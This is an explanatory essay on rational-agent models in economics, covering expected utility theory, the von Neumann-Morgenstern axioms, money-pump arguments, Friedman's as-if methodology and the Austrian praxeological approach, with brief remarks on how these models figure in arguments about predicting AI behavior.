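# Rational-agent models in economics and what they show about predicting AI behavior

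## The rational agent in economic theory

In economics, a rational agent is an idealized decision-maker that ranks its options in a consistent order and always takes the one it ranks highest. Economists use this agent, often called *homo economicus*, to model shoppers, firms, investors and bidders. Its best-known mathematical form is expected utility theory. The theory's central idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that the same lottery ticket could be worth buying for a rich man but not for a pauper, because a given sum matters less to someone who already has a lot of money. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern form, with a short list of conditions on choice and a theorem about them.

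The model assumes that the agent's wants have a consistent order and that its choices follow from them. It makes no assumption about what the agent wants, so someone who gives money to charity can fit it as well as a miser can.

### Preference, utility and gambles

In economics, a preference is a comparison between two things, all things considered, which is broader than the everyday meaning. In ordinary speech, Bonnie might prefer to go out with friends but stay at home because she promised to babysit. The philosopher Daniel Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that an economist would say she preferred to stay at home, because a preference includes everything that influences the choice except beliefs and practical limits.

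A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The word "utility" still misleads because it comes from philosophers who thought of utility as pleasure. If a person picks a banana over an apple, the banana's higher number only records that she ranks it higher, and is not a quantity in the banana that explains her choice.

Most choices have uncertain results. Economists treat such a choice as a gamble (or "lottery"), meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a gamble L yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then

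EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. Her utilities are 10 for a dry walk without an umbrella, 5 for a dry walk with one, and 0 for getting wet.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
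| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take it. A second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but his utilities are 8, 4 and 2. For him, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he should leave it. A choice between gambles therefore depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their order.

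The distances between an agent's utilities can be worked out from the agent's preferences among gambles. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926, as did von Neumann and Morgenstern after him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out step by step. We can ask each walker what chance of a dry, free-handed walk, with a soaking otherwise, would be exactly as good as carrying the umbrella. The first walker will say one half, since 5 lies halfway between 0 and 10. The second will say one third, since 4 lies a third of the way from 2 to 8. Leaving the umbrella at home offers a chance of 0.4, which is too low for the first walker but more than enough for the second. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number or adding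 a constant to them changes none of the agent's choices.

### The four axioms

Only some sets of preferences fit this scheme. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which ones, and economists now usually state their result as four conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. In the table, A ≽ B means the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means it is indifferent between them. pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may be outcomes or gambles.

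| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) | The agent can compare any two options. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | The comparisons line up in a single order, without circles. |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B | Some mixture of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in between. |
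| Independence | For any C and any p above 0 and up to 1: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C | A part that two gambles share makes no difference to which of them the agent prefers. |

Each of these axioms has its critics. A thoughtful person might violate completeness because she cannot say whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and this does not obviously make her irrational. (Economists who use the revealed preference approach define preference as whatever the agent picks, so completeness holds automatically, because the agent always ends up doing something.) Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has caused the most trouble in practice, because many people violate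 it in ways they are willing to defend, even though it seems harmless in the abstract.

### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two gambles L and M, the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when the expected utility EU(L) is at least as high as EU(M). Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

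The proof uses the same idea as the question put to the walkers. Continuity implies that every outcome between the best and the worst is as good as some gamble between those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble can serve as the outcome's utility. Independence implies that each outcome inside a larger gamble can be replaced with its matching best-or-worst gamble without changing how much the agent likes the whole. The ordinary rules of probability then reduce the larger gamble to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. That chance equals the larger gamble's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher one. For the first walker, taking the umbrella is equivalent to a 0.5 chance of the best outcome, and leaving it is equivalent to a 0.4 chance.

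This argument starts with the agent's preferences and derives a utility function that summarizes them, so the theorem gives no information about what goes on inside the agent. An agent could satisfy the axioms by multiplying probabilities by utilities, by following habits, or by looking up each answer in a very long list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers go further and argue that the same preferences also fit a description in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent does not maximize expected utility. The theorem alone therefore can't show that the agent's beliefs follow those laws or that it maximizes expected utility.

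The theorem also doesn't limit what the agent wants. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using representation theorems to test and train language models, but warns that a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and goals. The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms, and whether any real person, firm or machine does so has to be determined by observation.

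### A money pump

Each axiom has its doubters, but one argument for accepting them is that agents who break them can lose money by their own choices. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it with less than it began with.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A). The dean can also offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher title matters more to her than $500 in pay. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. Her preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity.

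The dean offers to replace contract A with C for a $20 bribe, and she pays. She pays another $20 to replace C with B, and a third $20 to replace B with A. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can make the same offers again.

An obvious objection is that she should see this coming. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can work out that once she holds B she will pay to get A back, so taking B means ending up with A minus her payments. She prefers C to that, so she stops after the first trade and keeps C, and the money pump fails.

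Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean announces that she may pay $20 at once to keep A for good. If she declines, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she declines that too, he will offer to swap A for C at no charge. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. Declining the middle offer therefore means ending up with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the middle offer. Declining the first offer therefore means ending up with B, and she prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so she pays. Her foresight led her to pay, although she could have kept A for nothing by turning down all three offers. The loss is smaller than in the first story, but a single fee is enough to make the argument. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* makes this point about the standard version, which descends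 from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

Gustafsson builds further money pumps against agents who violate completeness or independence. For agents who violate continuity, he finds only an argument that comes close to a money pump. Even where a pump works, it shows only that certain preferences expose an agent to loss if somebody makes the right offers. An academic with circular preferences who never meets a dean making such offers loses nothing, and she may keep those preferences all her life.

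### Four uses of one model

The rational-agent model has at least four uses, so people who argue about it are often arguing about different things. A psychologist may use it to describe how people think, claiming that they weigh outcomes by their probabilities and choose the option with the highest total. An economist may use it only to predict behavior, treating people *as if* they made these calculations without claiming that they do. Ludwig von Mises, of the Austrian school of economics, held that the core of the model is only that people act for purposes, with no utility numbers attached. He thought we know this by reasoning and that no observation could overturn it. A decision theorist may treat the model as a standard of good choice, which people ought to meet but often fail to meet. As Hausman remarks, chemists do not advise molecules, so this last use has no counterpart in the natural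 sciences.

The umbrella example shows how these uses differ. Suppose a researcher watches people at their front doors and finds that nobody calculates; they glance at the sky and take an umbrella if it looks grey. The model is then wrong as a description of thought, but it may still predict very well, since people who glance at the sky could end up carrying umbrellas on nearly the same days as people who calculate. Suppose the researcher also finds that half of them forget the umbrella whenever they are late for work. The model then predicts less well, but it can still serve as a standard for good choices. A walker who gets soaked because she forgot her umbrella has chosen badly by her own preferences, and her lapse no more refutes the standard than a wrong sum refutes arithmetic, a comparison Hausman uses to defend transitivity. Mises could reply that even the forgetful walker was acting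 for a purpose, which was to get to work on time.

An assumption can help predict behavior even if it is a poor standard of rationality. If a person may reasonably decline to rank literacy against long life, then completeness is a poor standard, but a model that assumes it might still predict her supermarket purchases very well.

Using a standard of rationality to predict behavior requires the further premise that agents come close to meeting it. Hausman makes this premise explicit, saying that a model of rational choice can predict what people do if they are approximately rational. Much of the dispute among economists is over whether they are, or whether something else, such as competition, can make the predictions succeed even if they are not. The predictive record also covers different kinds of rational-agent model. By Hausman's account, everyday economics relies mostly on the simple ranking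 of options, and much less on expected utility. Success in predicting how shoppers respond to prices therefore doesn't automatically support the VNM axioms.

The model's record in economics also matters for artificial intelligence, because arguments about AI use the same model. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) quotes the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who wrote that AI researchers aim to build "a synthetic homo economicus". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who work on keeping AI systems in line with human values have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will comply with expected utility theory, even though people often do not. The main argument for this assumption, the coherence argument, also moves from a standard of rational choice,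 supported by money pumps, to a prediction about how AI will behave. Both sides appeal to the model's record in economics. Those who expect AI to fit the model can point to a discipline built on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are critics, call it "wildly successful" in economics but then discuss the many ways in which real people depart from it.

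## Friedman's view: judge a model by its predictions, not its assumptions

The best-known defense of the rational-agent model in economics came out of a dispute about firms. Economists had long assumed that firms choose their prices and output to maximize profit. In the 1930s and 1940s, several researchers asked businessmen whether they did this, and many described something else. The Chicago economist Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that such answers had little bearing on the theory, because economists should judge a theory by its predictions. Backhouse (2009), in *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy*, credits the essay with a major role in resolving the dispute.

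### What businessmen told the surveys

In the standard theory, a firm expands its output until the revenue from one more unit (marginal revenue) only just covers the cost of making it (marginal cost). If q is output, R(q) is revenue, V(q) is the cost that varies with output and F is a fixed cost such as rent, then

profit = R(q) − V(q) − F,

and profit is highest where marginal revenue R′(q) equals marginal cost V′(q). The fixed cost F drops out of this condition. A higher rent lowers profit by the same amount at every price, so it gives the firm no reason to change its price unless it closes altogether.

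Take a workshop that spends $40 on wood and labor for each chair and sells fewer chairs at higher prices.

| Price | Chairs sold per week | Weekly profit, rent $500 | Weekly profit, rent $750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 28 | $620 | $370 |
| $90 | 25 | $750 | $500 |
| $105 | 18 | $670 | $420 |

The best of these prices is $90, whichever rent the owner pays.

In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch published 38 businessmen's answers to questions about pricing. *Theory of Full-Cost or Average Cost Pricing* (Kishore, 2020) gives the sample as 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders. Most of them worked out the full cost of a unit, including its share of fixed costs, and added an allowance for profit. Suppose the chair maker adds 50% to her full cost and expects to sell 25 chairs. At the lower rent each chair costs her $40 plus $20 of rent, so she charges $90, as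 the theory predicts. When the rent goes up, each chair costs her $70 and she raises her price to $105, although the theory predicts that she will leave it unchanged.

Later surveys have found similar results. Altomonte (2015) covers more than 14,000 European firms. Of those that set their own prices, roughly 75% said they marked up total cost and 25% said they marked up variable or marginal cost. In American industry data, prices also followed the cost of variable inputs less closely where fixed costs were likely to matter more. Full-cost pricing would produce this pattern, because when fixed costs are larger, variable costs are a smaller part of the total that the firm marks up.

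Lester (1946), in *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems*, extended the attack to hiring. In the theory, an employer hires workers until the last one adds only as much revenue as their wage, so higher wages should reduce employment. The critics cited findings that wages had almost no effect on employment, and they doubted that managers could make these calculations. According to Mongin (1997), in *The Marginalist Controversy*, the ensuing exchange in the *American Economic Review* ran from 1946 to 1953, and its leading papers were Lester's article and a reply by Fritz Machlup.

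Twenty years after his debate with Lester, Machlup (1967) restated his side in *Theories of the Firm*. His best-remembered argument compares a businessman to a driver overtaking a truck. A theory of overtaking would include the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, but a real driver sizes up the situation and goes. Similarly, a businessman need not calculate marginal cost for the theory to be useful.

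Machlup also limited what the theory could predict. If fog comes down on a busy road, we can predict that traffic will slow, but not that Mr. X will. Price theory can likewise predict how the price of cotton textiles will respond to a rise in wages, but not what a particular corporation will charge. He treated the theory's firm as a mental construct that links a change in conditions to a change in prices. The prediction about traffic may fail on an almost empty road, and he accepted that the simple model similarly does much less well in industries with only a few firms.

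### Prediction as the test

Friedman thought both sides had mostly argued about whether businessmen consult schedules of marginal cost and marginal revenue, when they should have asked whether the theory's implications match experience. Lester did offer some evidence on the second question. He argued that employment had not moved as the theory implied in Germany after the Papen plan, a 1932 recovery program, or in the United States after changes in the minimum wage. Of the other papers, only George Stigler's discussed this evidence. Friedman also thought Machlup had come "perilously close" to presenting the theory as true by definition.

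Friedman divides a theory into a language and a set of substantive hypotheses. As a language, a theory has no factual content and serves as a filing system. "Supply" and "demand," for example, are two headings under which an economist sorts the factors that affect a price. These headings are useful for bread, because few factors belong under both, but much less useful for daily movements in the stock market, where a rumor of a new profits tax could go under either.

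A substantive hypothesis makes claims about the world, and Friedman held that comparing its predictions with experience is "the only relevant test" of its validity. A prediction in his sense can concern the past, as long as the person making it does not yet know what happened. A hypothesis fails if experience contradicts its predictions often, or more often than those of a rival. But evidence can never rule out all hypotheses but one. For example, if a tax raises the price of a good by exactly the amount of the tax, either competition or a monopoly with a suitable demand curve could explain the rise. Economists therefore have to choose partly by simplicity and by "fruitfulness", meaning the precision and range of a theory's predictions and the further research it suggests.

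If models are judged by their predictions, surveys of businessmen are weak evidence about them. Friedman compared such surveys to asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives, although he allowed that surveys may suggest new hypotheses. His objection has some merit against the 1939 interviews, since a person can succeed without knowing why, but it doesn't apply to price data like Altomonte's, which record what firms did.

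### The ball, the leaves, the billiard player and the firm

One of Friedman's four main examples is a compact ball dropped from a roof. It falls very nearly as the formula s = ½gt² predicts, where s is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula holds exactly only in a vacuum, while the air at sea level presses at about 15 pounds per square inch. We can't tell from the pressure alone whether 15 is close enough to zero for the formula to work. We have to drop objects to find out, and the formula works for the ball but not for a feather. Friedman therefore treated a list of the conditions in which the formula works as an essential part of the hypothesis.

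He next proposed that leaves grow around a tree as if each leaf sought the most sunlight, knew the relevant physics and could move wherever it liked. This correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so where something shades that side. Leaves know nothing and stay where they are, but this as-if model only requires their density to be the same as if they sought sunlight and moved to it. Friedman preferred the ordinary explanation, that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests, not because it is more realistic.

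An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. Friedman wrote that we believe this because a player who could not somehow reach the same results would not be an expert. Similarly, firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue. The owner may say she prices at average cost, as the billiard player may say he "just figures it out".

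The ball example is less like the firm example than it seems. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, points out that the formula for the ball includes a real cause, gravity, and leaves out lesser ones. A physicist can improve it by adding air resistance. The other three examples replace the real process with a different one, so a model in which leaves calculate can't be turned into a model of how they grow through small corrections.

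The leaves, the player and the firm also differ in their aims and in the feedback they get. A leaf has no aim, while the billiard player wants to sink the ball and has practiced thousands of shots, seeing at once whether each one went in. The example also starts from an expert, so it excludes players for whom the hypothesis would fail. We can't assume any of this about the firm. Whether owners aim only at profit was part of the dispute, and a chair maker who charges $105 never sees the profit she would have made at $90. Friedman's answer was that competition drives out firms that stray too far from maximizing profit, but that claim needs its own evidence.

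### What "unrealistic" can mean

Friedman notoriously claimed in the essay that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". He reasoned that an important hypothesis explains a lot with a few factors, so it has to leave out most of the circumstances surrounding the events it explains. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market, he wrote, would have to include each trader's eye color. He added in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory.

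Critics answered that "unrealistic" can mean several things. A model of the chair workshop is *incomplete* if it leaves out the owner's eye color. It is *idealized* if it treats all chairs as identical, or every customer as knowing every price. It is *false* if it has the owner comparing marginal cost with marginal revenue when she actually adds 50% to her full cost. The philosopher Ernest Nagel drew distinctions of this kind in 1963. Incompleteness is not a defect, since every statement is incomplete, and physicists routinely use idealized cases such as the vacuum. A false statement about how firms behave needs a separate defense. In *F-Twist, Rationality and Political Institutions*, Nurmi counts Nagel among the critics who found Friedman's claim too sweeping because it ignores these differences.

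The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, makes the same complaint about the wheat market example. It shows that no theory can tell the whole truth, but not that a theory may say false things about the part it does describe. Mäki adds that if unrealistic assumptions were a virtue in themselves, a theory in which businessmen try to maximize their losses would be better still. Hoyningen-Huene replies that Friedman's footnote already rules this out. It does, but economists can still tell a useful false assumption from a useless one only by testing the theory's predictions.

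### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called Friedman's position the "F-twist". He took it to mean that a theory is vindicated if some of its consequences are approximately true, and that the realism of its assumptions is "quite irrelevant" (quoted in Hoover 2004, *Milton Friedman's Stance*). He objected on logical grounds. A theory trivially implies its own assumptions, so if observation shows an assumption to be false, one of the theory's predictions has failed. On this view, an economist who finds that only some of a theory's consequences hold should keep the part that holds and give up the rest, without using the successes to excuse the failures.

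Friedman's essay suggests a reply. Economists should test a theory only against the class of phenomena it is designed to explain. On this view, the leaf hypothesis covers only the density of leaves, so finding that leaves don't think doesn't contradict it. The reply works if economists say beforehand which phenomena a theory covers. If they decide afterwards, they can exclude any failed prediction from the theory's scope, and no evidence could count against it.

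Friedman also conceded more to his critics than the slogan suggests. He accepted that an assumption in one inquiry can be a testable implication in another. For example, under "basing-point pricing", sellers in different places quote delivered prices as if all the goods came from one agreed location. An economist might assume that firms seek profit by any means, including monopoly power, and predict this practice. A prosecutor might assume that the practice is a device for collusion and predict that investigators will find incriminating letters. Success in one use gives some support to the other, and Friedman said the amount depends on how closely related the two classes of phenomena are. So evidence about how managers make decisions has some bearing on a theory about prices.

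### Musgrave's three kinds of assumption

Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, attributed the problem to Friedman's failure to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too little effect on the phenomenon to matter. A domain assumption states where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the reasoning at an early stage. "Firms maximize profit" could be any of the three, and the evidence relevant to it depends on which one it is.

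| Kind of assumption | What "firms maximize profit" then means | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Other motives, and mistakes, have too little effect on prices and output to matter. | Whether predictions that ignore them come out right |
| Domain | The theory applies to firms that maximize profit, and to no others. | Whether the firms in question do maximize profit |
| Heuristic | The simple model is a first step, and later versions will add other motives. | Whether the later versions predict well |

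Machlup's defense mostly fits the negligibility reading. Suppose the government raises the tariff on foreign goods, so domestic firms can sell more at higher prices. Their managers may take some of the gain as longer coffee breaks and rounds of golf. Machlup argued that output would still rise, only a little less than if the managers had worked as hard as before. He was predicting the direction of the change, so the managers' slack hardly matters for his purpose, though it could matter a great deal to someone predicting how much output will rise.

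On the domain reading, surveys become directly relevant. If most firms mark up their full costs and so miss the most profitable price, the theory does not apply to them, and its predictions about the rest are of limited interest. On the heuristic reading, failed predictions by the simple model are no surprise, but economists can't base practical advice on it until somebody has built the later versions. By the 1960s some economists had begun to build them. They gave managers several goals at once and kept the plain profit model for industries under strong competition.

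Mäki finds a further problem in Friedman's comparison between profit and the vacuum. Physicists assume a vacuum to set aside a minor influence, air resistance, and study gravity alone. The pursuit of profit is the main force in the economist's model, so it corresponds to gravity. The counterpart of the vacuum is the assumption that no *other* motive has any effect. Dropping a ball through air may show that the air's effect is negligible, but the physicist still has to be right about gravity. Similarly, an economist may ignore managers' interest in golf, but still needs evidence that firms pursue profit or at least behave as if they do.

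### Is the essay instrumentalist?

Instrumentalism is the view that a theory is only a tool for making predictions, so it makes no sense to ask whether the theory is true. Realists think a successful theory succeeds because it is at least roughly true. Most readers have considered Friedman an instrumentalist. The economist Lawrence Boland defended him as one in 1979, arguing that Friedman's position was coherent and that every critic had misunderstood it.

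Two later readings dispute this. Mäki shows that the essay uses "as if" in two ways. In its general statements, things happen as if only the most important forces were at work, and those forces are real. In the example of the leaves, things happen as if a nonexistent force were at work. The general statements suit a realist, and Friedman also wrote that science looks for a simple structure beneath deceptive appearances, which would be an odd goal for someone interested only in predictions. Mäki acknowledges that he is rewriting the essay as well as interpreting it, and he sets aside the example of the leaves because it doesn't fit.

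Hoyningen-Huene keeps Friedman's example of the leaves. He connects the essay with the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", deliberately one-sided pictures that isolate what matters for a problem, and notes that Friedman put the word "assumptions" in quotation marks in about half of its 73 appearances. He observes that physicists once modeled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, although they knew that it consisted of separate particles, and that they could still be realists about physics in general. But replacing a real process with an invented one requires a reason to think that the two have the same effects. For Friedman's billiard player, the reason is his success at the table. Galbács (2019), in *Friedman's instrumentalism in F53*, also starts from Weber's ideal types but arrives at the instrumentalist reading, so the comparison with Weber does not settle the question.

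Friedman's research supports the view that he wanted more from a theory than a good fit to the data. Hoover cites a passage that Friedman wrote with the economist Anna Schwartz about the production of dressmakers' pins. They wrote that even if pin production had risen and fallen ahead of the whole economy for ninety years, in a perfectly regular pattern, they would still reject a "pin theory" of booms and slumps, because pins are a trifling part of the economy and nobody can think of a way for them to move the rest of it. A strict instrumentalist would have little reason to reject a theory with that record.

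### The record of predictions

All of these readings ultimately judge a model by its predictions, so the as-if defense needs a record of those predictions and a statement of where they hold. Friedman was willing to treat American cigarette companies as perfect competitors, meaning firms too small to influence the market price, when predicting how a permanent rise in the cigarette tax would affect retail prices. The same model would have failed during the Second World War. Costs rose while the government held prices down, so perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes. The companies produced substantially more, presumably because each wanted to protect its brand and market share. A statement of where a model holds therefore has to specify the kind of change as well as the kind of firm. Robert Lucas and Daniel Hausman later examined whether a model can be trusted after conditions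 change.

Friedman supported profit maximization in general by appealing to "countless applications" in which experience had failed to contradict it. He admitted that this evidence was extremely hard to document because it was scattered across studies of other problems. He also counted the theory's long use and the lack of an accepted rival as strong indirect support. All this support is weaker than he suggests. Economists may keep using a theory because they learned it as students, and a scattered record makes it easy to remember the successes and forget cases like the wartime cigarettes.

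Friedman's own standard requires comparing a model with a rival, and the surveys had supplied one, the full-cost rule. If rents go up and no workshop closes, the profit model predicts that the price of chairs will stay the same, while the full-cost rule predicts that it will rise. An economist could test the two against each other without asking owners how they set their prices.

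## The Austrian view: economic laws deduced from the fact that people act

Friedman wanted economists to settle disputes like the one over chair prices by comparing predictions with experience. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises held that experience can neither confirm nor refute an economic law. He treated economics as a branch of praxeology, a science of human action deduced from the premise that people act for purposes. In *Human Action* (1949), he wrote that the theorems of praxeology are a priori, or known by reasoning alone, like those of logic and mathematics.

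This view was less unusual in its day than it now appears. In *Economic Science and the Austrian Method*, Hoppe (1995) points out that the nineteenth-century economists Jean-Baptiste Say, Nassau Senior and John Cairnes described economics in similar terms. Lionel Robbins's 1932 book on the nature of economics drew heavily on Mises, and by Hoppe's account it guided economists' thinking about method for almost twenty years.

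### Why Mises thought the starting point was certain

Mises began with the proposition "man acts," which his followers call the action axiom. A person acts when she is dissatisfied with something, imagines something better and uses some means that she expects will help bring it about. A knee jerk is not an action, but a rash or mistaken purchase is, because the buyer expected it to do her some good. Mises therefore considered the phrase "rational action" redundant.

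This idea of rationality is much weaker than the one in the VNM axioms. Mises allowed a person's ranking of her goals to change from one moment to the next, and he treated constancy and rationality as separate matters. The academic who pays $60 to swap contracts in a circle makes three trades in sequence, and each is rational by Mises's standard because it fits some ranking she could have held at that moment.

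He defends the axiom by arguing that nobody can deny it without acting. A critic who writes an article against the axiom is pursuing a goal, spending time and effort on it, and giving up other things he could have done. If the axiom is certain and economists reason correctly from it, their conclusions are certain too. Data can then illustrate an economic law but can't refute it. Hoppe compares testing such a law to checking Pythagoras's theorem by measuring triangles.

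Mises's followers disagree about what kind of certainty this is. On the usual reading, Mises follows Immanuel Kant. Kant called a proposition *analytic* if logic and the meanings of its words are enough to show whether it is true, as with "all husbands are married," and *synthetic* otherwise. We need observation to check most synthetic propositions, but Kant thought we know some of them a priori, such as "every event has a cause," because our minds have to think in these terms. On this reading, the action axiom is also a synthetic a priori truth. But a rule about how we must think might not fit the world. Hoppe answers that people act as well as think. The mind meets the physical world through action, so he concludes that means, ends and costs are features of reality as much as of thought.

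Murray Rothbard, Mises's most influential American follower, based the axiom on Aristotle instead. In his 1957 article *In Defense of "Extreme Apriorism"*, he called it a law of reality rather than a law of thought, and held that people learn it from their inner experience of acting. He was willing to call it empirical in this broad sense, but he did not think any experiment could overturn it. *On Praxeology and the Question of Aristotelian Apriorism* (2013) criticizes the Kantian version for leaving a gap between reflection and perception, and for failing to explain how we acquire the concept of action. Rothbard's appeal to inner experience offers an answer to this, but a person's inner experience is weak evidence about anyone else. *The Vacuity of Ludwig von Mises's Apriorism* concludes that we have no idea what justification Mises himself had in mind.

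### From action to diminishing marginal utility

A standard example of a praxeological deduction is the law of diminishing marginal utility, which states that each additional unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the one before. Mises thought the concept of action already implied this law. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) wrote the argument out in formal logic, where every premise has to be stated. Walter Block is a prominent Austrian economist, so the examination was sympathetic to the school. They found that the law does not follow from their basic axioms of action, and that the standard argument relies on five further premises.

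In a simplified version of their example, Robinson Crusoe has three buckets of water. He could use a bucket for drinking, cooking, washing or watering his garden, and he ranks these ends in that order.

1. **He acts.** Crusoe drinks when he could have cooked, washed or gardened. The basic axioms have him do one thing at a time, for one end, so his choice shows that he ranks drinking above the other three.
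2. **He has a complete ranking.** His choice does not show how he ranks cooking against washing, because he did neither. Komendarczyk and colleagues have to assume that he ranks one of any two available ends above the other, without ties or circles. They count this among their basic axioms but call it a hidden premise of the verbal argument, since no finite record of choices could establish it. It is a stricter form of completeness and transitivity, because it leaves no room for indifference.
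3. **He plans how to use his water.** The five further premises enter here.

| Further premise | In Crusoe's case |
|---|---|
| Each unit goes to at most one end. | He can't set aside the same bucket for both drinking and washing. |
| A unit goes only to an end it can serve. | He doesn't count on water to satisfy his hunger. |
| Units of a good are interchangeable. | Any bucket would do for any of the four ends. |
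| Some good is scarce. | Three buckets can't serve all four ends. |
| Higher-ranked ends come first. | He doesn't set water aside for washing while he has none for drinking. |

4. **He loses a bucket.** The three buckets go to drinking, cooking and washing. If one spills, Crusoe gives up washing, even if he had meant to drink the bucket that spilled, because he can drink another. If he had only two buckets, losing one would cost him cooking, which he ranks higher. So a bucket is worth less to him when he has three than when he has two.

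The reasoning is valid, and a proof-checking program confirmed that the basic axioms don't contradict one another. But consistent premises may still be false of a particular person or good. Suppose Crusoe needs thirty logs to build a cabin. The thirtieth log is worth far more to him than the twenty-ninth, which seems to break the law of diminishing marginal utility. Austrians answer by defining a unit as the smallest amount that serves a purpose, here thirty logs. The law then holds, but we can no longer use it to work out what one more log is worth to him.

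The conclusion also covers only how Crusoe ranks his ends. It doesn't give the differences in utility that expected utility theory needs, so we can't use it to predict whether he would risk one bucket for an even chance of winning two.

### Nozick's objection

In *On Austrian Methodology* (1977), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that Austrians cannot consistently assume that units of a good are interchangeable. They hold that every choice shows a strict preference, never indifference. Yet treating Crusoe's buckets as units of one good seems to mean that he doesn't care which one he gets. If taking the left-hand bucket showed that he preferred it to the right-hand one, the two would be different goods. He would then have only one unit of each, so a law about additional units of the same good would not apply.

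Block replied in 1980 that a person may be indifferent between two identical cans of Coca-Cola before she chooses, but not once she has picked one, because she chose that can and not the other.

This reply saves the law but weakens the theory. It accepts that people can be indifferent, an attitude their actions never reveal, although Mises had said that we can learn about people's rankings only from their actions. Picking up one can also doesn't show that she preferred it to an identical one, because she wanted a drink and had to reach for one of them. Komendarczyk and colleagues decline to settle the dispute. Their own premise doesn't involve indifference and requires only that any unit can serve whatever end another unit can serve. They concede that adopting it still means taking a position on what counts as the same good. The premise is false if one of the buckets holds brackish water,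 which Crusoe won't find out by deduction.

### Is the axiom true by definition?

The action axiom raises a similar problem. If "action" means purposeful behavior, then "all action is purposeful" is true by definition, and it leaves open how much of what people do is action. If the axiom means that human behavior in general is purposeful, it is a substantive claim about people, and psychologists can look for exceptions.

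Economists had made related points before *Human Action* appeared. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist who had worked with Mises, argued in *Economics and Knowledge* (1937) that a priori reasoning covers only the plans of a single person. A baker may plan to sell a hundred loaves while her customers plan to buy sixty. Each plan makes sense on its own, but logic can't guarantee that the baker will discover her mistake and bake less. The claim that markets coordinate people's plans is therefore partly a claim about how people learn, and it needs evidence. A year later the British economist Terence Hutchison objected in *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory* that the propositions of pure theory don't rule out any conceivable event. He was especially suspicious of the phrase "other things equal," because an economist who doesn't list the other things can use it to excuse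 any failed prediction.

*Praxeology* (2025), a critique in *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, applies the dilemma to the claim that both sides of a voluntary exchange expect to gain. A researcher could measure separately whether people trade voluntarily and whether they expect to gain, and the claim might turn out to be false. But if "voluntary" just means that both sides expect to gain, nothing could refute the claim, just as nothing could refute "all dogs are green" if we called anything green a dog.

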